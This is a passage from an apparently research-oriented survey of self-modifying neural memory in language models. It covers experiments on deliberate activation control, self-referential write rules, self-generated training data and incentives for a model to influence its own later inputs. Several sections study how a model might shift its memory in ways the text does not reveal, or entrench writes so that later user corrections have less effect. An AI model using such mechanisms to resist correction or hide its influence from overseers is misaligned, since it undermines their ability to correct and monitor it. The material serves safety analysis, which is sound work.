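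Limited capacity makes the problem worse. A 128-by-128 matrix, the size that Qwen3.8's published dimensions suggest for each head, has room for 128 mutually orthogonal keys. Once those are in use, every new key must overlap with at least one of them, and a conversation of a few thousand tokens allows a few thousand writes. The controller can conserve space by using small values of θ. A deep memory doesn't have this exact limit, but its capacity is still finite.

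It is less clear how trained models use their gates. The Titans ablations show that forgetting and momentum help on average, but they don't show at which tokens α rises or whether η falls when the subject changes. Di Nepi and colleagues list gating dynamics, limited capacity and interference among the possible reasons their memory learned so little during use, but they didn't measure any of them. Their model's scores fell as sequences got longer, which would fit a memory that was filling up, but so did those of a baseline without a neural memory. They think the larger number of missing words was probably responsible.

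### Can a model change its activations on purpose?

In a Transformer, each layer reads from and adds to a running vector called the residual stream. Memory layers compute their keys, values and gates from this vector, so a model that could deliberately change its residual stream might be able to influence its memory without any change in the text.

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested something close to this at Anthropic. He asked nine Claude models to copy a sentence while either thinking or not thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums", and compared their activations during copying with a vector that represents the word. In every model, the representation was stronger when the model was told to think about the word than when it was told not to. Offering a reward for thinking about the word worked about as well as asking directly,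 while a remark such as "I often think about aquariums" had little or no effect. In most models, the representation stayed above its normal level even when the model was told not to think about the word. In Claude Opus 4.1, the representation faded by the last layer, so it did not affect the output.

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, also got a model to do small tasks silently. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 while it copied a sentence about a painting. Their method, which estimates which words an activation makes the model more likely to say, now or later, found "nine" in the middle layers and "seven" in later ones, though neither word appeared in the text. Such representations account for at most 10% of the variance in the activations, and the researchers report that similar instructions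 cannot alter how the model represents the text in the rest. If a gate responds mainly to directions in the rest, asking the model to think about something may not move the gate at all.

The most systematic measurements come from Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models*. They gave 25 open-weight models the same kind of copying task and combined six measures into a score from 0 to 1, which ranged from 0.059 to 0.538 across models. Every model could strengthen a concept on request, and nearly all could adjust its intensity when asked for a level from 1 to 4. Pushing a concept below its normal level was much harder, and most models only brought it back to roughly its level when unmentioned.

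Models had only rough control over timing. They could concentrate a concept near the end of a sentence fairly well, but less well at the beginning or in the middle. None could confine it to a chosen layer. The best score was 0.054 standard deviations, which is practically zero. Memory gates sit in particular layers and act on particular tokens, so a model with only this kind of control would probably disturb many keys, values and gates at once. That wouldn't prevent it from influencing its memory, but it would make a precise edit difficult.

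It isn't clear that more capable models are better at this. Gurnee and colleagues found that larger models more often represented the requested concept internally. In the tests by Kowalski and colleagues, however, size did not predict the score, newer models in most families did worse, and Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, scored highest. The two groups measured different things, and Kowalski and colleagues suggest that newer models may now control their activations in ways their benchmark misses. They also followed two Olmo models through training, and the score rose from between 0.09 and 0.23 early on to about 0.4, although nobody had trained the models to control their activations.

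### Control without a named target

In all of these tests, the researchers named the concept. A model would not have seen a name for a memory gate in its training text, so experiments in which the model has to use feedback to discover what to change are a closer comparison.

Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, borrowed their method from neurofeedback, where people learn to change their brain activity by watching a signal derived from it. They chose a direction in a model's activation space and showed the model up to 256 sentences, each labeled by which side of that direction its activations fell on. Then they asked the model to produce activations matching one of the labels. Sometimes the model wrote its own sentence (explicit control), and sometimes the researchers supplied one (implicit control).

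Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models partly succeeded in both versions, but the effects were much smaller when the researchers supplied the sentence, and close to zero in early layers. The models best controlled a direction that separated moral from immoral sentences. Directions that explained little of the variation in the activations were harder to control. Along the directions that explained the most variation, prompts that targeted a different direction often moved the activations further than prompts that targeted the right one. Ji-An and colleagues conclude that models can control only a small part of their activation space.

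Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, object that a model could do well on this task by spotting a pattern in the text. If the examples with label 1 are all about kindness, a model can score well by writing a sentence about kindness, without any access to activations. Having researchers supply the sentence doesn't fully remove the problem, because the model may have been planning a kind sentence before theirs replaced it. Lindsey makes a similar criticism and says his own experiment partly shares the weakness.

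Aoki and colleagues had four models repeat one sentence for 50 turns and gave them only a score to maximize, with no hint of what it measured. They compared scores that rewarded opposite directions, along with random scores. Out of 120 combinations of model, dataset, layer and measure, 45 showed a statistically significant difference in the expected direction. All the effects were small (under half a standard deviation), and most of the significant ones came from one sentiment dataset.

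Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues (2026) separated the two explanations more directly in *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs*. They let models write freely to raise or lower 42 scores computed from activations. Most of these scores would be hard to guess from the text. After 20 turns, Gemma-4-31B had moved its own scores by 24 points on a 100-point scale, and Qwen3.5-27B by 11. But a model of similar ability did just as well when it wrote the sentences and the scores came from the other model's activations. The models had learned which sentences scored highly, and being scored on their own activations gave them no detectable advantage.

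With the sentence held fixed, seven of the ten models showed no control over the score. The other three, Qwen3.5-27B, Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma-4-31B, scored 1.8, 1.1 and 0.4 points higher when trying to raise the score than when trying to lower it. Telling the Qwen models exactly how the score was calculated made no difference. Baldelli and colleagues tested models of 9 to 32 billion parameters, so a much larger one could behave differently.

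The dispute over whether this counts as self-knowledge matters less for neural memory than for claims about introspection. If a model plans a kind sentence and the researchers replace it, the plan still changes the activations, which could still change what a memory layer stores. The comparison between free and fixed text matters more, because choosing different words moved the scores about ten times as far as changing activations under the same words. For a model that writes as it works, the most effective way to influence its own memory may be to write something, which an overseer can read.

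### From activations to memory gates

None of these experiments shows that a model can control the gates of a neural memory. The researchers told the models to change activations in the residual stream, then measured those activations. They didn't record write strengths or forgetting rates, and they didn't test whether a model would do anything similar without being told to.

Small effects could still matter if the model sustained them. Suppose a forgetting gate is a sigmoid, a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and that it normally gives α = 0.001. Adding 0.5 to the sigmoid's input raises α to about 0.0016. Over 1,000 tokens, that reduces the share of an old memory that survives from 37% to 19%. The same push on θ at a single token would achieve very little. Weak but steady control would therefore have the most effect through the forgetting gate. Because this gate acts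 on everything the memory holds, such control would make memories fade faster or slower in general, rather than erase a chosen fact.

Models with neural memories might also learn this kind of control differently. Ji-An and colleagues note that people in neurofeedback studies train for hours or days, long enough for lasting changes in their synapses, while the language models in their experiments had only the examples in the prompt. A neural memory changes its weights during a session, but the usual inner loop trains it to return the controller's values rather than to raise a score, so there is no particular reason to expect those changes to improve control.

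Two of the three models that showed control with a fixed sentence come from a family that uses Gated DeltaNet memories, at least in its larger versions. This is suggestive at most, because Qwen3.5-9B, from the same generation, showed no control, and Baldelli and colleagues did not examine any memory states.

A direct test looks feasible on open-weight models like these. An experimenter could have a model copy the same sentence many times, asking it to remember the sentence in some trials and forget it in others, and record θ and α at every token. Other prompts should include the words "remember" and "forget" without asking the model to do either, since the words alone might change the gate values. The experimenter could then transfer only the memory state into a new conversation and ask about the sentence. If the instruction still affected the answers, it would have done so through the memory,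 because the model could no longer attend to the earlier text.

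## Models that generate their own learning targets and rates

The controller in Titans is fixed, so the same representation of the text always gets the same key, value and write strength. Some designs remove this limit by making the controller part of the memory, so one write can change how the model makes the next one.

### One matrix that rewrites itself

Schmidhuber's early network could rewrite all its own weights, selecting them by number and changing them one at a time. In *A Modern Self-Referential Weight Matrix That Learns to Modify Itself*, Irie, Schlag and colleagues (2022) replaced this method with the delta rule, which changes a whole association at once.

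A single matrix $W$ multiplies the input and produces the layer's ordinary output, a key $k$, a query $q$ and a number that a sigmoid turns into a write strength $s$ between 0 and 1. The network then looks up what $W$ returns for the query and for the key, and writes the difference:

$$W_{\text{new}} = W + s\,(Wq - Wk)\,k^{\top}$$

The formula leaves out a softmax that the network applies to the input, key and query. In Titans the query reads the memory to produce an output, but in this design it retrieves the value to store, so each write partly copies content from one place in the matrix to another. Because $W$ also produces the keys, queries and write strengths, every write can change those too. Gradient descent trains only the starting values of $W$. In practice the matrix uses four write strengths, one for each of its four parts.

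This brought no clear benefit on ordinary few-shot tests, where the network had to learn five kinds of image from a few labeled examples. With one example of each from Mini-ImageNet, it scored 47.0%, the same as DeltaNet, whose controller is fixed. With five examples of each, it scored 61.4% and DeltaNet scored 62.7%. It did better than DeltaNet when the task changed without warning, averaging 53.3% compared with 50.4% after a switch from handwritten characters to Mini-ImageNet photographs.

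Irie and colleagues also trained agents of about a million parameters on six video games at once and tested them on new levels. The self-modifying agent scored 20.0 on a normalized scale, DeltaNet scored 18.6, and a version without self-modification scored 15.3. The standard deviations were nearly 2 points, so the self-modifying agent's lead over DeltaNet may be noise. An agent whose weight changes were erased at regular intervals scored 16.1, so the benefit seems to depend on letting changes build up over a whole game.

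The agent could vary its write strengths, but in these games they stayed between 0.50 and 0.65. Irie and colleagues warn that in the long run there is "no guarantee" that self-modifications will preserve the objective the network was trained for. They did not test whether the objective changed in their experiments.

### Self-modifying Titans

In *Nested Learning*, Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to Titans. Their architecture, Hope, passes text through "self-modifying Titans" and then through layers that update more slowly. One memory stores content, and four others produce the key, the value, the write strength and the retention, which is the fraction of each memory that survives a write. All five are two-layer networks.

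The Hope paper writes η for the learning rate and α for retention, which correspond to θ and 1 − α in the Titans notation used here:

$$k = M_k(x), \quad v = M_v(x), \quad \theta = M_\theta(x), \quad 1-\alpha = M_\alpha(x)$$

Each memory then computes its own target by processing the value, giving $M(v)$. The write-strength memory, for example, takes as its target whatever strength it currently gives to $v$. If the memories are matrices and the key has length 1, a gradient step on the squared error gives the following update for all five, leaving out the factor of 2:

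$$M_{\text{new}} = (1-\alpha)M + \theta\,(Mv - Mk)\,k^{\top}$$

The paper's formulas differ from this. One version uses the loss $-\langle Mk, \hat v\rangle$, where $\hat v$ is the self-generated target. The gradient of that loss is $-\hat v k^{\top}$, but the paper drops the minus sign and then subtracts the result, which would store the target with its sign reversed. A correct gradient step adds $\theta \hat v k^{\top}$.

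The squared-error version subtracts the old response $Mk$ twice. With a fixed target and no forgetting, repeated writes would bring the memory's response to half the target, which a later layer could correct by doubling it. The double subtraction seems deliberate. *VisionHOPE* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) derives the same double subtraction from Hope's modified gradient descent, which adds a correction to the usual gradient. The Hope researchers found that ordinary gradient descent gave worse predictions.

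### How one write changes the next

Suppose every memory is a single number, the input is always 1 and nothing is forgotten. Hope rescales keys to length 1, so the key stays at 1. The write strength starts at 0.5, the value at 2 and the stored content at 1.

In the first write, the write-strength memory returns 0.5 for the key and 0.5 × 2 = 1 for the value, so it is 0.5 short of its target. It closes half of that gap, because θ is 0.5, and rises to 0.75. The value memory and the content memory follow the same rule. When the same input arrives again, the write is both stronger and aimed at a larger target:

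| | Write strength | Value | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| After one write | 0.75 | 3 | 1.5 |
| After two writes | 1.875 | 7.5 | 3.75 |

If the value had started at 0.5, the write strength would have fallen to 0.375 and then about 0.29. If it had started at 1, nothing would have changed. (Hope's double subtraction moves this balance point to 2, but starting values above and below it still move the write strength in opposite directions.) A fixed controller would have given the input a strength of 0.5 every time.

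A write can also make itself harder to correct. Suppose the memories are two-dimensional and the input (1, 0) has key (1, 0), value (0, 1) and write strength 0.8. Suppose also that the write-strength memory gives (0, 1) a strength of only 0.1. The first write lowers the strength for the original input from 0.8 to 0.24, most of the way to 0.1. It also changes the key for that input to (0.2, 0.8), which after rescaling has an overlap of only 0.24 with the old key.

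If the query for this input is still (1, 0), the model still reads from where it stored the first write. Suppose a user then sends a correction that the network represents in exactly the same way. The write strength multiplied by the overlap between key and query was 0.8 for the first write and is about 0.06 for the correction, so the correction has less than a tenth of the effect for the same error.

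This is a small example of entrenchment, but it depends on the numbers chosen. With other starting states, early writes could make later ones stronger, as in the table. No experiment with these architectures looked for this pattern in a trained model, and restoring the starting states would undo it.

### What stays fixed

In their announcement, Behrouz and Mirrokni say that Hope can "essentially optimize its own memory through a self-referential process", with unlimited looped levels of learning. But the form of the write rule and the loss stay fixed, and ordinary training sets the starting state of every memory.

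The query projection should stay fixed too. Behrouz and colleagues call it the only projection that doesn't adapt, but their update formula includes it among the changing memories, and one of their experiments removes an adaptive query. *Nested Learning Reproduction*, an independent implementation on PyPI, keeps the query fixed by default and makes an adaptive one optional. The choice matters for steering because a fixed query preserves one trained way of reading the memory while the keys change.

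The matrix version has a further limit. Its update can be written as multiplication by a matrix $T$ that is the same for all five memories:

$$M_{\text{new}} = M\,T, \qquad T = (1-\alpha)I + \theta\,(v-k)\,k^{\top}$$

Multiplying the $T$ from every write gives a single matrix $G$, and each memory's response to an input $x$ is $M_0(Gx)$, where $M_0$ is its trained starting state. Peng and colleagues prove a similar result for each chunk in their version, and multiplying the chunks' matrices together extends it to a whole input. Five memories that rewrite themselves therefore behave exactly like five frozen memories whose inputs are first multiplied by $G$, which changes with each write.

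This limits how the model can modify itself. It can't lower only its future write strength, because the same $G$ also changes its keys, values and stored content. In the two-dimensional example, the key had to change with the strength. A model can only reach write rules that its trained starting states already contain for some transformed input.

The equivalence doesn't hold exactly for Hope, whose memories are nonlinear networks, or for the matrix of Irie and colleagues, which has separate write strengths for its parts. Those designs may be better able to change one part of the controller without changing the others.

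### Keeping the feedback stable

The growth in the table is a practical problem. VisionHOPE uses five matrix memories to recognize images, and Peng and colleagues found that the unrestricted update made training diverge early. Each write multiplies the memories by $T$. If that enlarges them, the enlarged memories produce the next keys, values and write strengths, so the growth can compound.

They solved this by limiting the write strength in two ways. In the notation used here, the limits are

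$$\theta < \frac{\alpha}{\lVert v-k \rVert} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \theta \le \frac{2(1-\alpha)}{\lVert k \rVert^2}$$

A soft cap enforces the limit on the left, and a hard cutoff enforces the limit on the right. The soft cap flattens out as the strength approaches the limit, so it hardly changes small strengths. Together, the two limits guarantee that no memory grows larger overall than its starting state.

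The soft cap keeps a write from strengthening memories more than forgetting weakens them. In the one-number example with 10% forgetting, the first write would multiply every memory by 0.9 + 0.5 = 1.4 without the cap. The cap limits the write's strength to 0.1, reducing it from 0.5 to about 0.099, so the memories instead shrink by less than 0.1%.

When Peng and colleagues replaced the cap with a hard cutoff at the same limit, the network's write strength exceeded the limit in about half of all updates before the cutoff was applied. The other limit applied to only 0.0044% of updates in the full model, and removing it left accuracy unchanged.

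These limits would also slow entrenchment. In the two-dimensional example with 10% forgetting, they would cut the first write's strength from 0.8 to about 0.07, so the same drift would take many repetitions. But they restrict only the size of the memories, not their content. Many small writes in one direction could still change behavior without breaking either limit.

### How much self-modification helps

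Behrouz and colleagues trained Hope at two sizes, with 30 billion tokens of text for the smaller model and 100 billion for the larger. It predicted Wikipedia text better than either a Transformer or the original Titans, and it had the highest average on a set of common-sense tests:

| Model | Perplexity, 760 million parameters | Common sense | Perplexity, 1.3 billion parameters | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
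| Transformer | 24.18 | 50.1% | 17.92 | 53.4% |
| Titans | 20.08 | 51.7% | 15.60 | 56.8% |
| Hope | 18.68 | 52.3% | 14.39 | 58.0% |

Besides modifying itself, Hope differs from Titans in having slower-updating layers. In a separate comparison, removing those layers raised average perplexity from 12.24 to 13.04. Fixing the matrix that produces keys raised it to 13.77, and fixing the one that produces values raised it to 13.90 and lowered reasoning accuracy from 58.1% to 55.1%. Letting the model adapt its own values seems to help a good deal. Fixing the query slightly improved perplexity but lowered accuracy by 0.7 points. Behrouz and colleagues did not report results with only the write strength and retention fixed.

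Even with self-modification, Hope recalled less than a Transformer, which uses attention. In the hardest test with a single hidden item, at 16,000 tokens, Hope found the item 24.8% of the time, Titans 21.2% and the Transformer 40.8%. When the text contained several items with different keys, Hope scored 14.8%, Titans 8.2% and the Transformer 61.4%.

Hope scored perfectly on a set of tests that involve tracking a changing state, such as whether a string contains an odd or even number of ones. DeltaNet scored 98.2% on shorter strings and 10.1% on longer ones, and the Transformer failed completely on the longer strings. The self-referential matrix also scored perfectly, but so did a conventional recurrent network with fixed weights, so the skill doesn't require self-modification.

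The well-known continual-learning results in the same paper provide little evidence about this mechanism. For those tests, Behrouz and colleagues added the slower-updating layers to existing Llama 3 models and left out the self-modifying Titans.

Tests of VisionHOPE measure the benefit more directly, though only for images. A 22-million-parameter version classified 82.3% of ImageNet pictures correctly. Accuracy fell to 82.0% when Peng and colleagues fixed the parts that produce write strength and retention, and to 81.7% when they also fixed the parts that produce keys and values. Refreshing the controller after every image patch instead of every 14 patches raised accuracy by only 0.1 points, so fast feedback from one write to the next added almost nothing here. The version that refreshed every 14 patches ran nearly three times as fast.

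There is little independent evidence on language. smallhours19, in *HOPE*, reports that Google has released no official code or weights. smallhours19's reproduction has only 30.6 million parameters and learned from 0.3 billion bytes of text. Over 40 trials, it predicted hidden items better than a control model, by 2.59 bits per byte at a distance of about 1,000 bytes and by 2.10 at 6,600. It also needed stabilizing methods that the Hope paper doesn't mention, which fits what happened with VisionHOPE.

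The implementation on PyPI is meant to reproduce the mechanism, not the results. By default, it blocks the outer loop's gradients from passing through writes that the model makes as it reads, because this is more stable. An experimental setting lets the gradients through. The default gives the outer loop less information about how each write affected later predictions, so the same architecture can have quite different training incentives depending on the setting.

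### Models that write their own training data

A model can also choose what it learns by writing ordinary training data. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes SEAL, in which a model reads a passage and writes a "self-edit", such as a list of the passage's implications. The system fine-tunes the model on the self-edit, then asks it questions about the passage without showing the passage again. If the updated model does better, the outer loop trains the model to write similar self-edits.

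In symbols, the inner loop turns weights $w$ into $w'$ by fine-tuning on a self-edit $E$. The reward is

$$r(E, w) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } w' \text{ does better on the task than } w \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The reward for a self-edit depends on the model's current weights, so an edit that helps the model now might be useless to a later version. The researchers therefore had to keep generating and testing new self-edits as the model changed. Two standard reinforcement learning methods, PPO and GRPO, were unstable, so the researchers used a simpler method that keeps the successful self-edits and fine-tunes the model to produce them.

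Fine-tuning on SEAL's data raised accuracy on questions about the missing passages from 33.5% to 47.0%, and worked better than fine-tuning on data written by GPT-4.1. In a second test, the model learned visual puzzles from a few examples. It chose how to rotate, flip or resize the examples and set its own learning rate and number of training passes. After reinforcement learning, 72.5% of its self-edits led to a correct answer, up from 20% before. Zweiger and colleagues used a 1-billion-parameter model and only 19 puzzles, which they chose because a well-tuned system could solve them.

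SEAL rewards a model for the effect of its writes on its own later performance. It is a clear case of a model learning to shape its own future behavior, although only one update ahead and toward a goal that the researchers set. It also shows that an outer loop can teach this without differentiating through the update, because the loop only needs to try each self-edit and measure the result.

Because a self-edit is text, overseers can read the data and settings before anyone applies them. SEAL also can't change the update procedure. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) defines a self-edit more broadly, as any executable procedure a system uses to modify itself, which could include new code around the model. However, the study also limits the model to writing data and settings for a fixed procedure.

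Self-written data can also make existing behavior more resistant to later training. In *Self-Preservation in Language Models*, Cho, Chunara and Behrouz (2026) taught Qwen models a new task while mixing in questions and answers about older tasks, written by a frozen copy of the model. When a 4-billion-parameter model learned a Chinese-language task without this material, its average accuracy on four other tasks fell by 4.3 points. With the material, that average rose by 1.1 points, even though the material included none of those four tasks, and the model learned the new task about equally well.

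In another experiment, the model chose which two of four older tasks to rehearse. A 4-billion-parameter model that was told what the new task was kept 95.7% of its previously correct answers on tasks it hadn't rehearsed, compared with 92.9% when the rehearsal tasks were chosen at random. Smaller models did no better with their own choices than with random ones.

Despite the title, Cho and colleagues studied capabilities rather than goals, and they told the models what to preserve. The same method might protect a disposition, but they did not test that. With the total amount of training data fixed, replacing 59 of 256 new examples with rehearsal reduced the largest drop on other tasks from 1.56 to 0.68 points, but it also reduced the improvement on medical questions from 1.17 to 0.49 points.

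## Whether training the write rule rewards influence over later behavior

SEAL directly rewards a model for how its self-edits affect its later performance. Neural memories usually aren't trained with such a reward, but ordinary training still adjusts the write rule according to how each write affects later predictions. Training can therefore favor writes that influence what the model computes later. It favors writes that influence the model's later inputs only if the model's own outputs help determine those inputs.

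### How a later prediction gives credit to an earlier write

A language model makes a prediction at every token, and the outer loop lowers the sum of the prediction losses, $L = L_1 + L_2 + \dots + L_T$. (These are separate from $\ell$, the memory's own loss.) Suppose the controller computes the write strength at token $s$ by applying a sigmoid to $w \cdot x_s$, where $w$ is a set of slow weights. By the chain rule,

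$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = \sum_{s=1}^{T} \frac{\partial \theta_s}{\partial w}\left(\frac{\partial L_s}{\partial \theta_s} + \sum_{t=s+1}^{T} \frac{\partial L_t}{\partial \theta_s}\right)$$

The first term in the brackets is the write's effect on the current prediction, and the inner sum is its effect on every later one. Losses from before token $s$ drop out because the write came too late to affect them.

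For a matrix memory without momentum, and with the later inputs held fixed, each later term is

$$\frac{\partial L_t}{\partial \theta_s} = -\left\langle \frac{\partial L_t}{\partial M_t},\ \nabla \ell_s\, D_{s+1} \cdots D_t \right\rangle, \qquad D_r = (1-\alpha_r) I - 2\theta_r k_r k_r^{\top}$$

where the angle brackets mean multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. The surprise $\nabla \ell_s$ gives the direction and size of the change. The $D$ matrices determine how much of it survives later forgetting and overwriting, and $\partial L_t / \partial M_t$ measures how much the later prediction depends on it. Gradients for the other gates, the keys and the values have the same structure, so training can also lower the forgetting gate at later tokens to preserve an earlier write that is still useful.

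Suppose the memory is a single number that starts at 0, the key and value are both 1, and θ = 0.25, so the write moves the memory to 0.5. The best memory value is 0 for the current prediction but 1 for two later predictions. With squared-error losses, the three gradients with respect to θ are 2, −2 and −2. They add up to −2, so training strengthens the write even though a stronger write makes the current prediction worse.

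Forgetting weakens this credit over time. With α = 0.01 at every token, the gradient from one prediction shrinks in magnitude from −2 to about −1.2 if the prediction comes 100 tokens later, and to about −0.0002 if it comes 1,000 tokens later.

In some designs, the write rule is trained only through its effect on predictions of later text. In *Universal Test-Time Training*, Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026) built a neural memory that every layer of the network shares. The model reads text in chunks of 4,096 tokens, and its writes take effect only in the next chunk, so a write's strength has no effect on predictions in its own chunk.

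They also trained a version that stopped gradients from passing between one layer's reads and other layers' writes, without changing how the model ran. Freezing the memory during use raised the loss by 0.0011 nats (a unit of prediction loss) in this version and by 0.0080 in the ordinary one. Training had taught the ordinary model to rely more on what it wrote. Both increases are small next to a total loss of about 3 nats per token, and the models had only 124 million parameters.

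In transformers without neural memory, later losses also train earlier computation, because later tokens can attend to earlier activations. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, distinguish two ways early computation could help later. In "pre-caching", the model computes features that don't help with the current token but will help with later ones. With "breadcrumbs", the features that help with the current token also happen to help later. To tell the two apart, they trained "myopic" models without the gradient terms that connect later losses to earlier computation.

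The first experiment used an artificial task in which a model sometimes had to add up the sines of ten earlier numbers, which was much easier if it had already computed each sine. The ordinary model computed each sine in advance, even when there was a 90% chance that the sine would never be needed. Its normalized loss was 0.096, compared with 1.10 for the myopic model and 1.26 for a model that always answered zero. On natural text, the small GPT-2 model did little pre-caching, but a model with 2.8 billion parameters did a non-negligible amount.

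Training can therefore teach a model to prepare for later predictions even when this makes the current one less accurate. But under the definitions used here, such preparation is mostly recording, because storing a sine value for later use doesn't change the model's goals.

### When the text is fixed

In pretraining, the next token comes from a document that is already written. Even if the model gives "brief" a probability of 0.9, it reads "long" next if that is the word in the document. Its memory writes can't change any later token, so the derivative of the later text with respect to the memory is exactly zero. Training therefore rewards a write only for improving predictions of that fixed text.

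This rules out some worrying incentives, because a model can't lower its loss by making a user easier to predict, avoiding a hard topic or inviting an instruction that is easy for it to follow. If it writes a goal to memory and later text contradicts that goal, a memory that still favors the goal makes its predictions worse, so training weakens the write.

Training on fixed text can still reward memory writes that preserve a disposition, because people in documents have lasting dispositions. Someone who refuses to compromise in chapter two will probably refuse again in chapter nine, so a write that keeps the model predicting refusals will lower the loss. If developers later use the model to generate an assistant's replies, the same kind of write could, as a side effect, make the assistant's behavior persist. Nobody appears to have tested for this in a neural memory.

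Tandon and colleagues trained the outer loop of their design only on fixed text, so it never rewarded or penalized the models for influencing their own later inputs. The models did have that influence in one test after training, when 3-billion-parameter versions read 8,000 tokens from books and then generated another 8,000, updating their weights on what they had generated. Qwen, a separate language model, predicted the generated text better than text from a model with full attention, and about 20 samples looked reasonable to the researchers.

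### When the model learns from its own outputs

In reinforcement learning, the model generates outputs and gets a reward, and training makes outputs that led to unusually high rewards more likely. Let $a_t$ be the output at step $t$, and let its advantage $A_t$ be the total reward that follows minus the total the model could have expected at that point. If $J$ is the expected total reward and $\pi$ is the probability the model gives to an output, then

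$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta_s} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t \ge s} A_t\, \frac{\partial \log \pi(a_t)}{\partial \theta_s}\right]$$

A write gets credit for making high-advantage outputs more likely. The advantage includes rewards that depend on how a user, a website or a computer program responded. The training program only needs to record which outputs came before high rewards, so the gradient doesn't have to pass through the user.

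Suppose a support assistant can answer a customer in two ways. A full answer earns a reward of 0.6 now but leads to a difficult follow-up question that earns only 0.2. A narrower answer earns 0.5 and leads to an easy follow-up that earns 0.9. If training counts only the immediate reward, it favors the full answer. If it counts both rewards equally, it favors the narrower answer, which earns a total of 1.4 rather than 0.8, and strengthens any earlier memory write that makes the assistant answer narrowly. With training on a fixed transcript, the same write would get credit only if it helped predict what the assistant in the transcript said.

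Even without a user, the model influences its own inputs. When it works through a mathematics problem, each step becomes part of what it reads next, so a reward for the final answer reinforces memory writes that lead to more helpful reasoning.

One common method is to have the model generate many transcripts, keep those with the highest rewards and train on them as if they were ordinary text. SEAL learns in essentially this way. The gradient treats each transcript as fixed, but the filter favors transcripts in which the model's influence raised the reward. The text still depends on the model, even if the training is called "supervised".

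*METTA* (Najar, Hasani and colleagues, 2026) trains a neural memory end to end in this way. Its agents control simulated robots or navigate mazes, with several attempts at each task. The memory resets after every attempt, and only a short summary carries over. The method passes gradients through the memory's updates and computes the advantage across all the attempts, so a reward on a later attempt can give credit to an action on an earlier one. The agent succeeded more than half the time on robot tasks from families it hadn't seen in training.

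In mazes that gave a reward only at the goal, the agent explored new areas on later attempts and repeated itself less. By exploring, the agent influences its later inputs, because it moves to places where it will see something new. The designers want this influence here, which makes it hard to ban influence of this kind outright.

### How far ahead the credit reaches

Training can't credit a write for effects that occur after the training sequence ends. Behrouz and colleagues trained on 4,000-token sequences, so only effects within that length could count. Tandon and colleagues trained mostly on 8,000-token sequences, then briefly on sequences of up to 128,000 tokens. At one update per 1,000 tokens, an 8,000-token sequence contains only seven updates that can affect a later loss.

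Training on longer sequences takes more computer memory, because the training program must store every step to work backwards through them. A common solution is truncated backpropagation through time, which splits a sequence into windows and stops the gradient at each boundary. *Approximate Adjoint Models for Memory and Compute-Efficient Online Learning of Hybrid Models* (2026) points out that this introduces a systematic bias, because the training program discards every effect that crosses a boundary.

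In the one-number example, the length of the window determines whether training strengthens or weakens the write. With all three predictions in the window, the gradient is −2 and training strengthens the write. If the window ends after the first prediction, the gradient is +2 and training weakens it. If the window ends after the second, the gradients from the two predictions cancel.

A model can keep its memory across a point where training cuts the gradient. *TTT in VLA Models* (2026) describes robot controllers that process a long demonstration in segments. The model can read what it wrote in earlier segments, but no gradient flows back to those writes. *Physical Time as a Missing Dimension of Robot Policy Memory Dynamics* (2026) uses a similar arrangement for a recurrent robot memory, which resets only when an episode ends. In both cases, training teaches the model how to read old memories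 but not how to write memories that will be useful in later segments.

Gradients can still cross the boundaries between the chunks that speed up memory updates, because each chunk starts from the final memory of the one before, as *TNT* (2025) describes. Sun and colleagues note that an earlier write affects a later memory by remaining in the running total, and it can also change the surprise that determines a later write. The second effect works only across chunks, so training can't reward a write for changing another write's surprise within the same chunk.

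Some designs remove the direct reward for preparing the memory for later use, although the memory still carries information forward. *DeltaNet-PC* (2026) trains a memory without backpropagation through time, using only information available at each step. The stable default in the PyPI implementation of Hope also blocks gradients from passing through earlier writes.

In reinforcement learning, the horizon also depends on the discount factor γ, which reduces rewards more the later they arrive. In the support example, the narrower answer earns 0.5 + 0.9γ and the full answer earns 0.6 + 0.2γ, so training favors the narrower answer whenever γ is above about 0.14.

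A short horizon limits what training selects for, but the controller keeps writing in the same way however long the text is. If training rewards hard-to-overwrite writes only because they preserve a name over a few pages, those writes could still have effects long afterwards.

### An experiment on hidden incentives

Krueger and colleagues ran the closest experiments on whether training teaches learners to exploit such influence. They call a learner's effect on its own future inputs auto-induced distributional shift. In their terms, an incentive to cause this shift is present if the shift would help the learner, revealed if training would teach the learner to cause it (and otherwise hidden), and pursued if the learner acts on it. A learner may not pursue a revealed incentive, for example because the learner is too small to work out how.

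This makes it hard to interpret a failure to find the behavior in a large system. Krueger and colleagues therefore designed tests so simple that a learner should pursue any incentive its training reveals.

In the first test, a learner predicts two random numbers, both of which average zero. Predicting 0 for both minimizes the expected error on the current step. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for one number, the other loses all its randomness on the next step and becomes easy to predict. Predicting just over 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error on the first number, so it lowers the total error over the two steps if the other number's variance is above 0.25. A learner that minimizes only its current error should never do this.

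The second test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move. The agent can't see that move, and its reward depends on both choices:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more on the current step, but cooperating earns 1 more on the next. An agent that always cooperates gets 0 per step, and one that always defects gets −0.5. Krueger and colleagues set the discount factor to zero, so the agent was supposed to ignore the future and defect. Cooperation is normally the good outcome, but here it counts as failure because it shows that the agent has learned to give up immediate reward to influence its own future inputs.

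Ordinary gradient-based learners almost always passed both tests. The researchers then added population-based training, in which many learners train in parallel. Every $T$ steps, this outer loop replaces the worst 20% of learners with copies from the best 20% and randomly adjusts settings such as learning rates. With large populations and small $T$, the learners often failed.

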